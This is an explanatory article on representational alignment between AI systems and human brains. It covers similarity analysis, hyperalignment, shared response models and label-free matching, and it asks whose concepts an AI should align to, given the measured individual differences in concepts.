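# Whose concepts should AI align to? Variation between individuals, ages and cultures

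## What does it mean to align an AI's representations with people's?

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems do what people want. Most of that work concerns behaviour. Developers gather human ratings of a system's answers and train the system towards answers that people rate highly. Some researchers also study how a system organises what it knows and compare this with how human brains do it. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "representational alignment" for how closely the representations inside different systems, living or artificial, match one another. The term also covers the work of making them match.

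Two systems can give the same answers while working differently inside. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same ordered list by quite different steps. The same can happen in image recognition. In ordinary photographs, an animal's outline and the texture of its coat appear together, so a person who goes by shape and a network that goes by texture will mostly give the same name to the same picture. Nobody notices the difference until a picture separates shape from texture. This is one reason to compare systems by their concepts as well as their answers. A more contested reason is the hope that an AI with human-like concepts would learn human values more easily. However, Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that aligned representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned behaviour.

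Comparing concepts is also difficult because no fact settles how far apart a robin and a penguin should lie in someone's mind, whereas a test of behaviour can often have a right answer, such as that a photograph shows a cat. The only standard available for concepts is how people actually organise them, and since people differ, somebody has to choose whose organisation to use.

### What a representation is, and how researchers observe one

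A representation is the pattern of activity in a brain or an AI model that stands for a thing, a word or an idea. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the activity of a brain region at one moment as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. Seeing a robin and seeing a penguin produce different points. The distances between the points make up the region's representational geometry, and they show which things the brain treats as alike. These distances matter for thinking because other brain areas that read the activity can easily group things whose points are close together and ignore the differences between them. In an AI model, each axis is an artificial neuron, and anyone with access to the model can read its value exactly.

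Nobody can do that with a living human brain. The usual instrument is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in the oxygen content of blood. When neurons become active, fresh blood flows to them over the next few seconds, so the scanner records a slow by-product of neural activity. It divides the brain into voxels, cubes typically two or three millimetres across that each contain a great many neurons, and gives one number for each voxel. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) note in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, fMRI covers the whole brain at once, through tens to hundreds of thousands of voxels and without surgery, while recordings from neurons themselves give much finer detail in space and time. In most of this literature, a person's "representation of a robin" is therefore a list of voxel values, each combining signals from all the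 tissue in that voxel.

Good fMRI data take a lot of work to get, so studies tend to cover a few people in depth. For *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (2023), Hebart, Contier and colleagues scanned three people over twelve sessions each while showing them 8,740 photographs of 720 kinds of object. The participants wore custom head casts to keep them still, and the team still had to remove the traces of head movement, heartbeat and the scanner from the data. Every session repeated the same 100 photographs just to check how consistent the recordings were.

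Asking people is cheaper. For the same project, 12,340 participants recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at pictures of three objects at a time and chose the odd one out. Someone who sees a robin, a penguin and a salmon and picks the salmon has in effect judged the two birds to be alike. The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triples, too many to ask about, so Hebart and colleagues collected 4.70 million answers and fitted a statistical model to them. The model places every object on 66 dimensions, such as how colourful or how animal-related it is, and uses these to predict answers that were not used to fit it. Other experimenters have people rate the similarity of pairs of pictures on a scale, or drag pictures around a screen until similar ones lie together.

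People's similarity judgements only partly match their brain scans. Kriegeskorte and Kievit report that distances between activity patterns in the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain involved in recognising objects, closely match people's judgements. Living things are separated from lifeless ones in both, and faces from bodies. But people also distinguish strongly between humans and other animals and between natural and man-made objects, and those divisions are faint in the scans. An alignment target depends on the task people are given as well as on who is asked. *Individualizing Representational Similarity Analysis* (Levine and Schwarzbach, 2021) describes an experiment in which separate groups arranged the same images by background, colour, function or shape and produced different geometries. A further group, left to arrange the images freely, produced a geometry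 close to that of the group that sorted by function.

### Comparing two geometries

Researchers can't compare two people's geometries by matching their brain activity voxel by voxel, because there is no rule for matching the voxels in one brain to those in another. Comparing a brain with an AI model is harder still, since the model has no voxels. The standard solution is representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Researchers show both systems the same items and record one activity pattern per item. Within each system, they compute a distance between every pair of patterns, often 1 minus their correlation, and enter the distances in a square table called the representational dissimilarity matrix. They then correlate the corresponding entries of the two tables. Because this compares only distances,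 the patterns themselves never have to be matched across systems. Judgements also yield distances, so the same procedure can compare a brain with a questionnaire, or either with an AI.

This example shows the arithmetic with three animals: a penguin, another bird and a salmon. Person 1 sorts them by kind, which puts the two birds close together, while Person 2 sorts them by habitat, which puts the penguin close to the salmon.

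| Pair | Person 1 (by kind) | Person 2 (by habitat) |
|---|---|---|
| robin–penguin | 1 | 4 |
| penguin–salmon | 4 | 1 |
| robin–salmon | 4 | 4 |

Both columns have a mean of 3. Person 1's distances differ from the mean by −2, +1 and +1, and Person 2's by +1, −2 and +1. Multiplying these differences row by row and adding the products gives −2 − 2 + 1 = −3. The squared differences in each column add up to 6, so the correlation is −3/6 = −0.5.

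A correlation of 1 would mean that the two people space the pairs in the same proportions, and 0 would mean that one person's distances don't help predict the other's. At −0.5, a pair that is close for one person tends to be distant for the other. Both people put the robin far from the salmon, but the score is still negative because correlation depends on the contrasts between pairs, and the one pair each person treats as close is a pair the other keeps apart. Both geometries form the same triangle, with the animals at different corners. When two people each have one close pair among three animals, the only possible scores are 1, if they choose the same pair, and −0.5, if they don't.

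Real studies use many more items. A set of 92 images, which Nili and colleagues use for illustration, yields 4,186 distances. They recommend correlating the ranks of the distances instead of the raw values, because distances measured with fMRI need not grow in proportion to those in a model. (In the animal example the ranks also give −0.5.)

The resulting number depends on the method and on the scale of the comparison. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine one system that devotes 99 per cent of its neurons to signal A and 1 per cent to signal B, and another that does the reverse. Similarity analysis would score them as very different, but a regression that predicts one system's activity from the other's would score them as identical, since each contains all the information in the other. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares language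 models with one another on passages of web text. The models' geometries correlate at about 0.53 over the whole set of passages, but at only about 0.10 within the smallest neighbourhoods, each covering half a per cent of the set. Systems can therefore share the broad layout of a domain but differ in which close neighbours they group together. The same calculation can be used to compare models with people, so a single score for "agreement with humans" could hide the same kind of difference.

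### Why two people's data disagree

Two people's brain scans may fail to match because of measurement noise alone, or because the two brains hold the same geometry in different places. The geometries themselves may also differ, as they do when one person sorts concepts by kind and another sorts them by habitat. Only in this last case do the people organise the concepts differently.

Placement is the easiest of these to rule out. With just two voxels, Person 1 might respond to the robin with activity (5, 1), to the penguin with (5, 2) and to the salmon with (1, 1.5). The birds are 1 apart, and the fish is about 4 from either. A third person who also sorts by kind might respond to the same animals with (1, 5), (2, 5) and (1.5, 1), which swaps the roles of the two voxels. The two people's responses look quite different voxel by voxel, but the distances between the animals are identical. Similarity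 analysis ignores placement by design. Researchers who want to pool activity patterns across brains have to undo the differences in placement, using methods such as hyperalignment.

Separating noise from a real difference between people requires measuring the same person more than once. If a person's geometry is consistent across days but matches other people's poorly, the difference is probably real. A poor match is uninformative when the person's own measurements barely correlate with each other. Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014), in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, scanned people on two separate days and found geometries that were stable and unique to each individual. A related check is whether a person's brain activity predicts their own similarity judgements better than it predicts someone else's, which noise alone would not cause.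 *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* applies this check to finer distinctions between similar objects.

The consistency of repeated measurements also limits how well any model can score. This limit, the noise ceiling, is the best score a perfect model could reach on a given set of data. A model's score means little without it, since a correlation of 0.3 is poor if the ceiling is 0.9 but excellent if the ceiling is 0.3. Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for the ceiling. For the upper bound, they average everybody's dissimilarity matrices and correlate each person's matrix with that average. The result is slightly too high because the average includes that person's own matrix. For the lower bound, they leave each person out in turn and correlate that person's matrix with the average of the rest.

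The name "noise ceiling" can mislead, because the ceiling also falls when people differ. For Persons 1 and 2, the lower bound compares each person with the other, so it is −0.5 even though the example contains no noise. A researcher who saw only that figure might attribute it to noise from the scanner.

Figures from Hebart and colleagues help separate the two causes. When different people judge the same three objects, the ceiling for predicting the odd one out is about 68 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. When the same person judges the same three objects twice, the ceiling is about 86 per cent. The second figure is somewhat high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials after the original and people may have remembered their answer. Even so, much of the 18-point gap probably reflects stable differences between people. The 66-dimensional model predicts about 64 per cent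 of answers, which is close to the ceiling for people in general but far below the ceiling for a single person.

Most comparisons don't get this far because they average people first. Averaging is justified when people share the same geometry. Nili and colleagues simulated twelve noisy participants with the same true geometry, and the group average came closer to it than the individual matrices did. Where people's geometries differ, averaging removes the differences along with the noise, and can produce an arrangement that nobody has. In Levine and Schwarzbach's study, averaging changed the result. Emotion geometries taken from each participant separately matched activity in the insula, a fold of cortex involved in feeling, but not in ventral temporal cortex. The averaged geometry matched activity in ventral temporal cortex instead.

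Comparisons between AI and people also commonly pool data across people. *Comparing brain, human, and machine perceptual similarity of visual images* averages the ratings of three to six people for each pair of images before comparing them with more than 600 AI models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews a study that used a separate 66-dimensional space for each of two earlier AI models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, but a single one for all its human participants. Participants can also be analysed separately. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) computes agreement between AI models and brains for eight people individually, and finds that it peaks in much the same visual areas in all of them. This is good evidence about where in the brain such models fit best, but weaker evidence that the eight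 people share one geometry, since a model could fit eight somewhat different geometries about equally well.

### Measuring, bridging and increasing

Muttenthaler and colleagues sort research on representational alignment by its objective. Measuring means scoring how far two systems agree without changing either. Studies of how concepts vary between individuals, ages, languages and cultures do this, as do studies of whose concepts present AI systems resemble. Bridging means bringing the representations of two systems into a shared space so that researchers can compare or combine them directly, as hyperalignment does for brains. Increasing means changing at least one of the systems so that the two agree better.

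The choice of people becomes a design decision only when the aim is to increase alignment. Measuring alignment can be symmetrical, because the correlation between Person 1 and Person 2 is the same whichever comes first. Training an AI towards human data is asymmetrical, because developers can adjust a model's parameters but not a brain's. Any peculiarity of the people who supplied the data therefore becomes part of the target. In one project that Muttenthaler and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted the representations of image-recognition networks to fit people's odd-one-out choices, and the networks then did better at several other tasks, including learning from few examples. The choices came from a large online crowd, which appears in the formal description of the method as "a representative human participant".

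The framework has no procedure for choosing that participant. It lists five things a researcher controls: the systems being compared, the data, the measurements, the way of turning measurements into representations, and the formula for scoring agreement. Muttenthaler and colleagues discuss which humans to align towards in only one sentence, in a paragraph on risks, where they call the question "paramount" and leave it to further work.

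## How are different brains placed in a common space?

Researchers need a common space, a shared set of coordinates for the activity of all the brains involved, to pool recordings from different people or to use a model fitted to one person's brain to predict another's. Representational similarity analysis does not need one, because it does not have to match activity in one brain to activity in another. The way researchers build the space affects any alignment target made from it, because each method keeps some of what is particular to a person and discards the rest.

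### Why anatomy is not enough

The simplest approach matches brains by shape. Software warps each person's scan until its folds line up with a standard template, and each position on the template then counts as the same place in everyone. Barbarant, Meyniel and Thirion (2026), in *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding*, argue that this falls short because no template can match every detail of a person's folds, and because the folds don't strictly determine where a function sits. Van Uden, Nastase and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space*, accept that anatomy may be good enough for locating whole functional areas, but argue that it cannot, even in principle, line up the fine patterns inside them.

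Guntupalli, Feilong and Haxby (2018), in *A computational model of shared fine-scale structure in the human connectome*, measured how much fine detail is lost when brains are aligned by anatomy. For each point on the cortex, they computed a connectivity profile, which records how closely activity there follows activity at many other places in the brain. They then correlated one person's profile with the average profile of the other people, first at the same point and then at points nearby. If the brains are well aligned, the correlation should fall quickly with distance. After anatomical alignment, a step of 3 millimetres lowered it by only 0.005. After functional alignment, which matches brains by how they respond, the same step lowered it by 0.21. Two recordings of the same resting person also show a clear drop over 3 millimetres, which indicates that the fine detail is real and that anatomical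 alignment loses it.

A common remedy is to blur every scan. In *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model* (2015), Chen, Chen and colleagues split 16 people who had watched the same television episode into two random groups and compared the groups' average activity in one region. The correlation was 0.26 with unblurred data and rose as the data were blurred more. Blurring raises the correlation by removing fine patterns, which Guntupalli and colleagues found are closely related to fine distinctions between the things a brain represents. A target made from blurred data would therefore tend to keep the difference between animals and tools but lose some of the difference between a robin and a penguin.

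### Rotating one brain into another

Hyperalignment, which Haxby and colleagues introduced in 2011, starts from a recording of several people watching the same film. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, set out the mathematics. Person i's recording from a region forms a table B_i, with one row for each moment of the film and one column for each voxel. The columns of two people's tables don't correspond, but the rows do, because everyone saw the same scene at the same moment. The aim is to find, for each person, a matrix R_i that brings the rows of B_i as close as possible to the group mean M:

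minimise Σ_i ‖B_i R_i − M‖², where M = (1/N) Σ_i B_i R_i

The double bars mean the sum of the squared entries of the difference. Each R_i must be orthogonal, so it can rotate or mirror a person's set of patterns but cannot stretch or bend it.

If M is held fixed, the best R_i has an exact solution. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

‖B_i R_i − M‖² = ‖B_i‖² + ‖M‖² − 2 tr(R_iᵀ B_iᵀ M)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A rotation leaves lengths alone, so only the last term depends on R_i, and the best rotation is the one that makes this trace largest. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and a second rotation, so B_iᵀM = UΣVᵀ. The trace then equals tr(Σ VᵀR_iᵀU), which is the sum of the stretch factors in Σ, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of the matrix VᵀR_iᵀU. That matrix is orthogonal, and no entry of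 an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry is exactly 1, which happens when R_i = UVᵀ. This is the Procrustes solution.

The group mean and the rotations depend on each other, so the calculation must be repeated. In the usual procedure, described by Van Uden and colleagues, researchers choose one person arbitrarily as the reference, rotate a second person's data to fit, average the two, rotate a third person's data to that average, and continue until everyone is included. They then align everyone again to the resulting template, average again, and compute each person's final rotation to this last average.

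As a two-voxel example of rotation, suppose brain A responds to a robin with (1, 0) and to a salmon with (0, 1), while brain B responds to the robin with (0, 1) and to the salmon with (−1, 0), where a negative number means activity below average. With A as the reference, BᵀA has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). This matrix is already a rotation with no stretch, so R is the same matrix. It turns any pattern (x, y) into (y, −x), a quarter-turn clockwise. Brain B's robin pattern moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and its salmon pattern from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), matching brain A's responses. The distance between the robin and salmon patterns is √2 in each brain, both before and after the rotation.

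A perfect fit to two patterns proves little, because some rotation or reflection will always line up two pairs of patterns that have the same lengths and spacing. A better test uses an item that was left out of the fitting. Suppose brain A responds to a penguin with (1, 1), which is equally far from its robin and its salmon. If brain B responds with (−1, 1), the rotation carries this to (1, 1), so the penguin responses match too. If brain B responds with (1, 1), its penguin is closer to its robin than to its salmon, and the rotation carries it to (1, −1), a distance of 2 from brain A's penguin. This is why researchers fit the rotations on one part of a film and test them on another.

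A rotation preserves every distance within a person, so it can't make people who organise things differently match. In the earlier example, the person who sorts animals by kind has the robin and the penguin 1 apart, while the person who sorts by habitat has them 4 apart. Under any rotation, the mismatches for those two animals will add up to at least 3. The rotation discards only the position of each response in the tissue, which matters little for studying concepts. The group mean M discards more because it averages people after rotating them. A target built from M would therefore contain only the average and lose each person's geometry, which the individual tables B_i R_i preserve.

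### From one region to the whole cortex

A single rotation of the whole cortex could mix signals from unrelated places, such as the back and front of the brain. Searchlight hyperalignment prevents this by working in small overlapping patches. Van Uden and colleagues used discs with a radius of 20 millimetres, one centred on every point of the cortical surface, each containing about 610 points. They computed a rotation within each disc and added the overlapping results into one large transformation. The sum is not an exact rotation, but Haxby and colleagues report that it mostly preserves distances within a small neighbourhood.

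Hyperalignment brings large gains over anatomical alignment. Guntupalli and colleagues used recordings of 11 people watching a full-length film. The local representational geometries of different people had an average correlation of 0.21 after anatomical alignment and about 0.32 after searchlight hyperalignment. In a harder test, a program had to identify which 15-second segment of the film a person was watching by comparing that person's activity with other people's. It succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time after anatomical alignment and 13.7 per cent after hyperalignment. Guessing would succeed less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

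The first of these gains is puzzling, because a rotation cannot change a geometry. Haxby and colleagues explain that hyperalignment confined to one fixed region does not change how well people's geometries agree. The increase comes from the overlapping discs, which let signals move between neighbouring patches of tissue, so that the patch with a given label holds more of the same information in everyone. People's concepts did not become more alike, but anatomical alignment had been comparing patches that only partly corresponded. A study that relies on it will tend to overstate how much people's local geometries differ.

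A smaller part of the benefit comes from filtering. The transformation gives little weight to points whose activity other people don't share, which removes noise and also some of what is peculiar to the person. Guntupalli and colleagues separated the effects of filtering and realignment for connectivity profiles. Agreement between people rose from 0.15 with anatomical alignment to 0.67 with a version of hyperalignment fitted to those profiles. Filtering alone raised it only to 0.22, so most of the gain came from finding the right correspondence.

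The differences that remain between people after hyperalignment are informative. Haxby and colleagues describe a comparison of every pair of brains before and after alignment. Alignment made the differences smaller, as expected, but in 82 per cent of the searchlights it also made them more consistent from one set of recordings to another, because it removed anatomical mismatches that had obscured them. Differences in fine patterns also predicted general intelligence better than differences in coarse patterns did.

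High scores after alignment don't prove that people are alike, because an average that fits many people moderately well can predict one person better than that person's own noisy data, even if the person is unusual. In scans of 20 people at rest, Guntupalli and colleagues could predict a person's connectivity profiles slightly better from the average of the other people (a correlation of 0.66) than from another session with the same person (0.64), probably because a single session is noisy and averaging over 19 people reduces the noise. Van Uden and colleagues found something similar with encoding models, which predict brain activity from features of what a person sees or hears. Models trained on 17 hyperaligned people generally predicted the eighteenth person's responses to a nature documentary better than models trained on that person's own data.

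Hyperalignment as described so far requires everyone to watch the same film. Connectivity hyperalignment removes this requirement by changing the rows of the table. Each row records how strongly the voxels in a patch are connected to one target elsewhere in the brain. Every brain has the same set of targets, so the rows correspond even if people watched different things or nothing. Applied to the film data, this method raised the agreement of local geometries to 0.31 and the identification of segments to 10.4 per cent, both slightly below the results of the version fitted to responses. It was better at matching connectivity (0.67 against 0.58). Each version best preserves the kind of information it was fitted to, so choosing between them involves a small decision about what the common space is for.

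Barbarant and colleagues replace the rotation with optimal transport, a technique for moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for matching a point in one brain to a point in another is (1 − α) times the difference in their responses plus α times a measure of their anatomical distance. Agreement between people was best when α was between 0 (responses alone) and 1 (anatomy alone), so the folds carry some useful information. However, the method gives each point in the new brain a weighted average of several points in the old one. This smooths the patterns and, unlike a rotation, may not preserve distances.

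### Keeping only what people share

The shared response model of Chen and colleagues goes further than rotation and separates the common part of people's responses from the rest. It describes person i's recording as

X_i = W_i S + E_i

Here X_i has one row per voxel and one column per moment, S is a time course of k shared features, W_i shows how those features are laid out in person i's brain, and E_i is the remainder. Researchers choose k, usually far below the number of voxels, and fit the model by alternating between two steps. With every W_i fixed, S is the average of W_iᵀX_i across people. With S fixed, each W_i comes from the singular value decomposition of X_i Sᵀ, the same calculation as in hyperalignment. To add a new person, they keep S fixed and fit only that person's W.

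Reducing the number of features suppresses noise very effectively. For the television episode, a model with 50 features gave a correlation between the two groups a third higher than the heaviest blurring did, and it did not blur responses across the cortex. The drawback is that E_i contains both the scanner noise and every genuine response that the group doesn't share, and the model cannot separate the two. As *Incorporating structured assumptions with probabilistic graphical models in fMRI data analysis* (2020) makes explicit, the model assumes that people share one underlying response, so fitting it cannot test whether they do.

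Averaging weakens signals that only a minority of people share. Suppose two people out of twenty are birdwatchers who respond differently to two kinds of warbler, and the other eighteen don't. If nothing in the others' responses correlates with this difference, averaging shrinks the birdwatchers' signal to a tenth of its size. When k is small, the model will probably drop the distinction, because a feature that helps to describe only two people does little to reduce the total error. A target built from S would then not distinguish the two warblers.

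To test how much this can matter, Chen and colleagues had forty people listen to a 15-minute story with two possible interpretations. Half had received background information favouring one interpretation and half the other. Questionnaires confirmed that the two groups understood the story differently, though equally well. A classifier trained on the original brain data identified a new listener's group 72 per cent of the time. Given only the response shared by all forty, it was right 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers then removed the shared response, fitted a second model within each group to what remained, and reached 82 per cent. The recordings therefore contained the difference in understanding, but in the part that a model of the shared response leaves out. The researchers could fit the second model only because they already knew who belonged to which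 group. A developer who had only the shared response would have no sign that listeners had understood the story in two ways.

### Matching without labels

Most of these methods assume that one person's response to a picture of a robin corresponds to another person's response to the same picture. Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport makes no such assumption. It starts from two tables of distances, D for one person and D′ for the other, with the labels removed, and looks for the matching that best preserves the distances. If Γ_ik is the share of item i that the matching assigns to item k, the method minimises

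Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

over all i, j, k and l. An item should therefore go to an item that stands in similar relations to everything around it.

Ordinary comparison matches each animal to itself. For the person who sorts animals by kind and the person who sorts them by habitat, this gives squared differences of 9, 9 and 0 for the three pairs. Matching without labels can instead pair the first person's robin with the second person's penguin, the penguin with the salmon and the salmon with the robin, which makes all three differences 0. The two triangles have the same shape, so the match is perfect even though no animal corresponds to itself. Another perfect match pairs only the penguin with itself. Researchers put the labels back afterwards and count how many items were matched to themselves. Because the method uses only the relations among a person's concepts, and not which concept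 is which, it succeeds only if those relations are distinctive enough to identify each item.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, applied this method to colour. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people to judge how similar pairs of colours looked, using 93 colours. They then formed random groups of 128 people, built one similarity structure for each group and matched the structures without labels. Between two groups with typical vision, 51 per cent of colours were matched to the same colour, against 1.1 per cent by chance, and for 94 per cent the right colour was among the five most likely matches. Between two colour-blind groups, 57 per cent were matched exactly. Between a typical and a colour-blind group, only 3.8 per cent were.

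An ordinary comparison would have missed that failure. In an example pairing of a typical and a colour-blind group, the distance tables correlated at 0.66, lower than the 0.88 between two typical groups but still high by the standards of this field. Kawakita and colleagues attribute the failure to the colour-blind groups placing reds and greens close together within an otherwise similar layout. The same researchers found this pattern with an AI model in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. The colour structure of GPT-4, an older language model, could be matched without labels to that of people with typical vision. When it was compared with that of colour-blind people, only 1.08 per cent of colours matched, despite a correlation of 0.67. A developer who looked only at the correlation might have concluded that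 the model represented both groups reasonably well.

These results concern groups. Each participant judged at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, and Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person. Masafumi Oizumi, one of the study's leaders, acknowledges in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that the study did not examine individual differences. Two groups of 128 could match well even if many of their members differed, because averaging would hide the differences.

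Keith Allen objects in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that a shared structure does not show a shared experience. He uses an old thought experiment in which a tomato looks to one person the way grass looks to another. If the swap were systematic, both people could still judge all the similarities in the same way. Kawakita and colleagues largely agree, and treat matching structures as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experience. The objection has less force against using such structures as an alignment target, because a developer would be copying the relations among people's concepts and not how anything feels.

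### How much data a new person needs

Early hyperalignment required a long film because the rotation has to work for things the person has not yet seen. The original work used 110 minutes of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, and Van Uden and colleagues used 63 minutes of documentary. Haxby and colleagues report that rotations fitted to films carry over well to other experiments, unlike those fitted to a small set of controlled stimuli.

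Reconstructing the picture a person is looking at typically used to take dozens of hours of scanning for each person. Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues (2024) reduced this to one hour in *MindEye2*, during which the new person looks at 750 pictures. They first trained a network on seven other people, each with 30 to 40 hours of recordings. Each person has their own linear map from 13,000 to 18,000 voxels into a common space of 4,096 dimensions, and the rest of the network is shared. With one hour of data, the system picked the picture a person had seen out of 300 candidates 57.4 per cent of the time, and picked the right brain recording for a given picture 79.0 per cent of the time. With all 40 hours, both figures were above 98 per cent. An hour of scanning takes no less time than showing someone a documentary, so the main advance over hyperalignment is that the new person doesn't have to see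 the same pictures as anybody else.

MindEye2 doesn't need people to have seen the same pictures, because an AI model provides the common reference. Scotti and colleagues train the network to predict, from brain responses, how CLIP, a model that relates pictures to captions, represents each picture. The linear maps are not rotations, so they need not preserve the distances between a person's responses, and training rewards keeping only the features of a response that help to predict CLIP's representation or the picture itself. This is harmless for reconstructing pictures, but it would be a problem for anyone who wanted to use the resulting space as a human standard for AI, because an AI model helped to shape it.

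More recent systems reduce the demands on the new person further. *Duala* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses about an hour of scanning, and reports more than 81 per cent accuracy at matching pictures to brain recordings. *ZEBRA* (2025) needs no training scans from the new person. It tries to separate the part of a brain response that reflects the picture from the part that reflects the person, and uses only the former. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) has the same goal, and notes that one picture can evoke markedly different responses in different people and even in the same person on different occasions. Both treat variation between people as interference. If two people's responses differ because they organise what they see differently, a system that achieves this goal discards that difference.

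In *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI*, Jassim, Bosch and colleagues (2026) align brains without using shared pictures or an AI reference. They trained a separate network for each of four people to predict part of the person's brain response to a picture from the response to another showing of the same picture, without access to the picture itself. This discards what changes between showings and keeps what is stable, including what is stable only in that person. The researchers then found rotations between the four resulting spaces. A decoder trained on one person kept most of its accuracy on another's rotated data.

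This is better evidence of a shared geometry than ordinary hyperalignment gives, because the method doesn't use any information about which responses should correspond. But it comes from four people looking at photographs, and a decoder can keep most of its accuracy while missing finer differences between people. Each person also completed all 40 scanning sessions, so for now the method reduces the need for shared pictures but not the time in the scanner.

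## How much do concepts differ between individuals?

If people organised concepts in nearly the same way, a target built from averaged or shared responses would suit almost everyone. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do by asking 1,799 people in the United States about familiar things. Half of them judged ten animals and the other half judged ten American politicians. Each participant compared one item with every pair of the other nine, answering questions such as "Is a finch more like a whale or a penguin?" Each participant answered all 36 questions twice.

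People repeated their own answer 88 per cent of the time, so few of them can have been guessing. Marti and colleagues report average agreement of 50 per cent between different people, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent across the words. They conclude that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree, which is probably too strong. If a share p of people choose the first of two options, two random people give the same answer with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than a half. The 33 per cent therefore can't be a plain rate of agreement, and the figures presumably come from a stricter measure of consistency. People's whole sets of answers are better evidence of how much their concepts differ.

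### Counting the variants of a concept

Two people who answer a few questions differently may still share a concept, since everyone is slightly inconsistent. Marti and colleagues therefore sorted the people who had judged each word into clusters. They treated the members of a cluster as having the same concept and giving different answers only through inconsistency. They did not fix the number of clusters beforehand. Their statistical model, a "Chinese restaurant process", gives simpler groupings a head start, which the answers can then outweigh. With their settings, the starting probability of one particular grouping of n people into clusters of sizes x₁ to x_k is

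(x₁ − 1)! × … × (x_k − 1)! / n!

For three people, the probability that all share one cluster is 2!/3! = 1/3. Each of the other four groupings has probability 1/6. In one of these, all three people are in separate clusters, and in the other three, two people share a cluster and the third is alone.

The answers then change these odds. Two people with unrelated concepts would match on half the questions by chance. Marti and colleagues set the model so that two people in one cluster match on 88 per cent, the rate at which people match themselves, and "having the same concept" here means only being expected to match at this rate. Each matching answer therefore multiplies the odds that two people belong together by 0.88/0.5, or about 1.76, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.12/0.5, or about 0.24, so one mismatch outweighs two matches. For two people considered alone, the odds favour a shared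 concept only if they match on at least 26 of the 36 questions.

With samples of up to 100 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 clusters for animals and 9 to 19 for politicians. The probability that everyone shared a single concept was close to zero for every word.

A sample of this size will miss rare variants. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited catch, and Marti and colleagues borrowed their solution. If many species turn up only once, there are probably many others that nobody has caught. The basic formula adds to the observed number

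((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₁ is the number of clusters with one member and f₂ the number with two. Suppose 90 people form nine clusters, of which four have one member and two have two. The formula adds about 4, for a total of 13. A refined version, which also uses clusters of three and four people, gave between about 5 and 50 variants for each word in the population.

For choosing an alignment target, the number of variants of a concept matters less than how people are spread among them. The chance that two random people share a concept was about 14 to 70 per cent for animals and 13 to 33 per cent for politicians. This chance is the sum of the squared shares of the variants, and it can't be larger than the largest share. For the animal with a figure of 70 per cent, at least 70 per cent of people must therefore have had the same variant, so an average would describe most people well.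 Seven equal groups would produce a figure of 14 per cent, and an average of those groups could easily describe nobody. Marti and colleagues conclude that most of the people one meets have a measurably different concept, which holds for all of the politicians but not for every animal.

A second experiment avoided comparisons. A small group listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and 1,000 other people then answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a finch is smart. The number of clusters was similar, 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement may be about the word "graceful" rather than about seals.

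They regard their counts as conservative, because ten items and a few dozen questions can reveal only coarse differences and because the American participants were fairly alike. Both points are fair, but other features of the study could make the counts too high. The study repeated questions within a single session, so a participant who decided at the start to go by habitat would have answered consistently without necessarily having a different concept from someone who went by kind. Levine and Schwarzbach's sorting experiment showed how far such a choice can change a geometry. The model also assumes that everyone is equally inconsistent, so a careless participant who matches nobody may count as a separate variant, and clusters of one raise the species estimate most.

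Another problem is that the model sorts people into separate groups even if they differ by degrees, and the number of groups depends partly on its settings. *Inferior parietal lobule and early visual areas support elicitation of individualized meanings* describes a study in which people listened to a story and listed the words that each passage brought to mind. Pairs of lists ranged from strikingly similar to very different, along a smooth continuum. The counts from Marti and colleagues are therefore good evidence that people differ by more than noise, but weaker evidence that a word has any particular number of meanings.

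### People expect others to agree

For each answer, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. The guesses averaged about two-thirds almost regardless of actual agreement, and rose noticeably only when it exceeded about 80 per cent. Even people whose answer hardly anybody shared tended to believe that they were in the majority. The guesses were not random, since their rank correlation with actual agreement was 0.45. The same people also answered the accompanying similarity questions consistently, so they were paying attention but had a poor idea of how much others differ.

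This makes it hard to detect disagreement about concepts by asking people about it. If a developer asked the people who supply similarity judgements to mark the cases where others could reasonably answer differently, on this evidence those people would miss many of them. Asking many people the same question and looking at the spread of their answers is more reliable, but it requires keeping the individual answers and not only the average.

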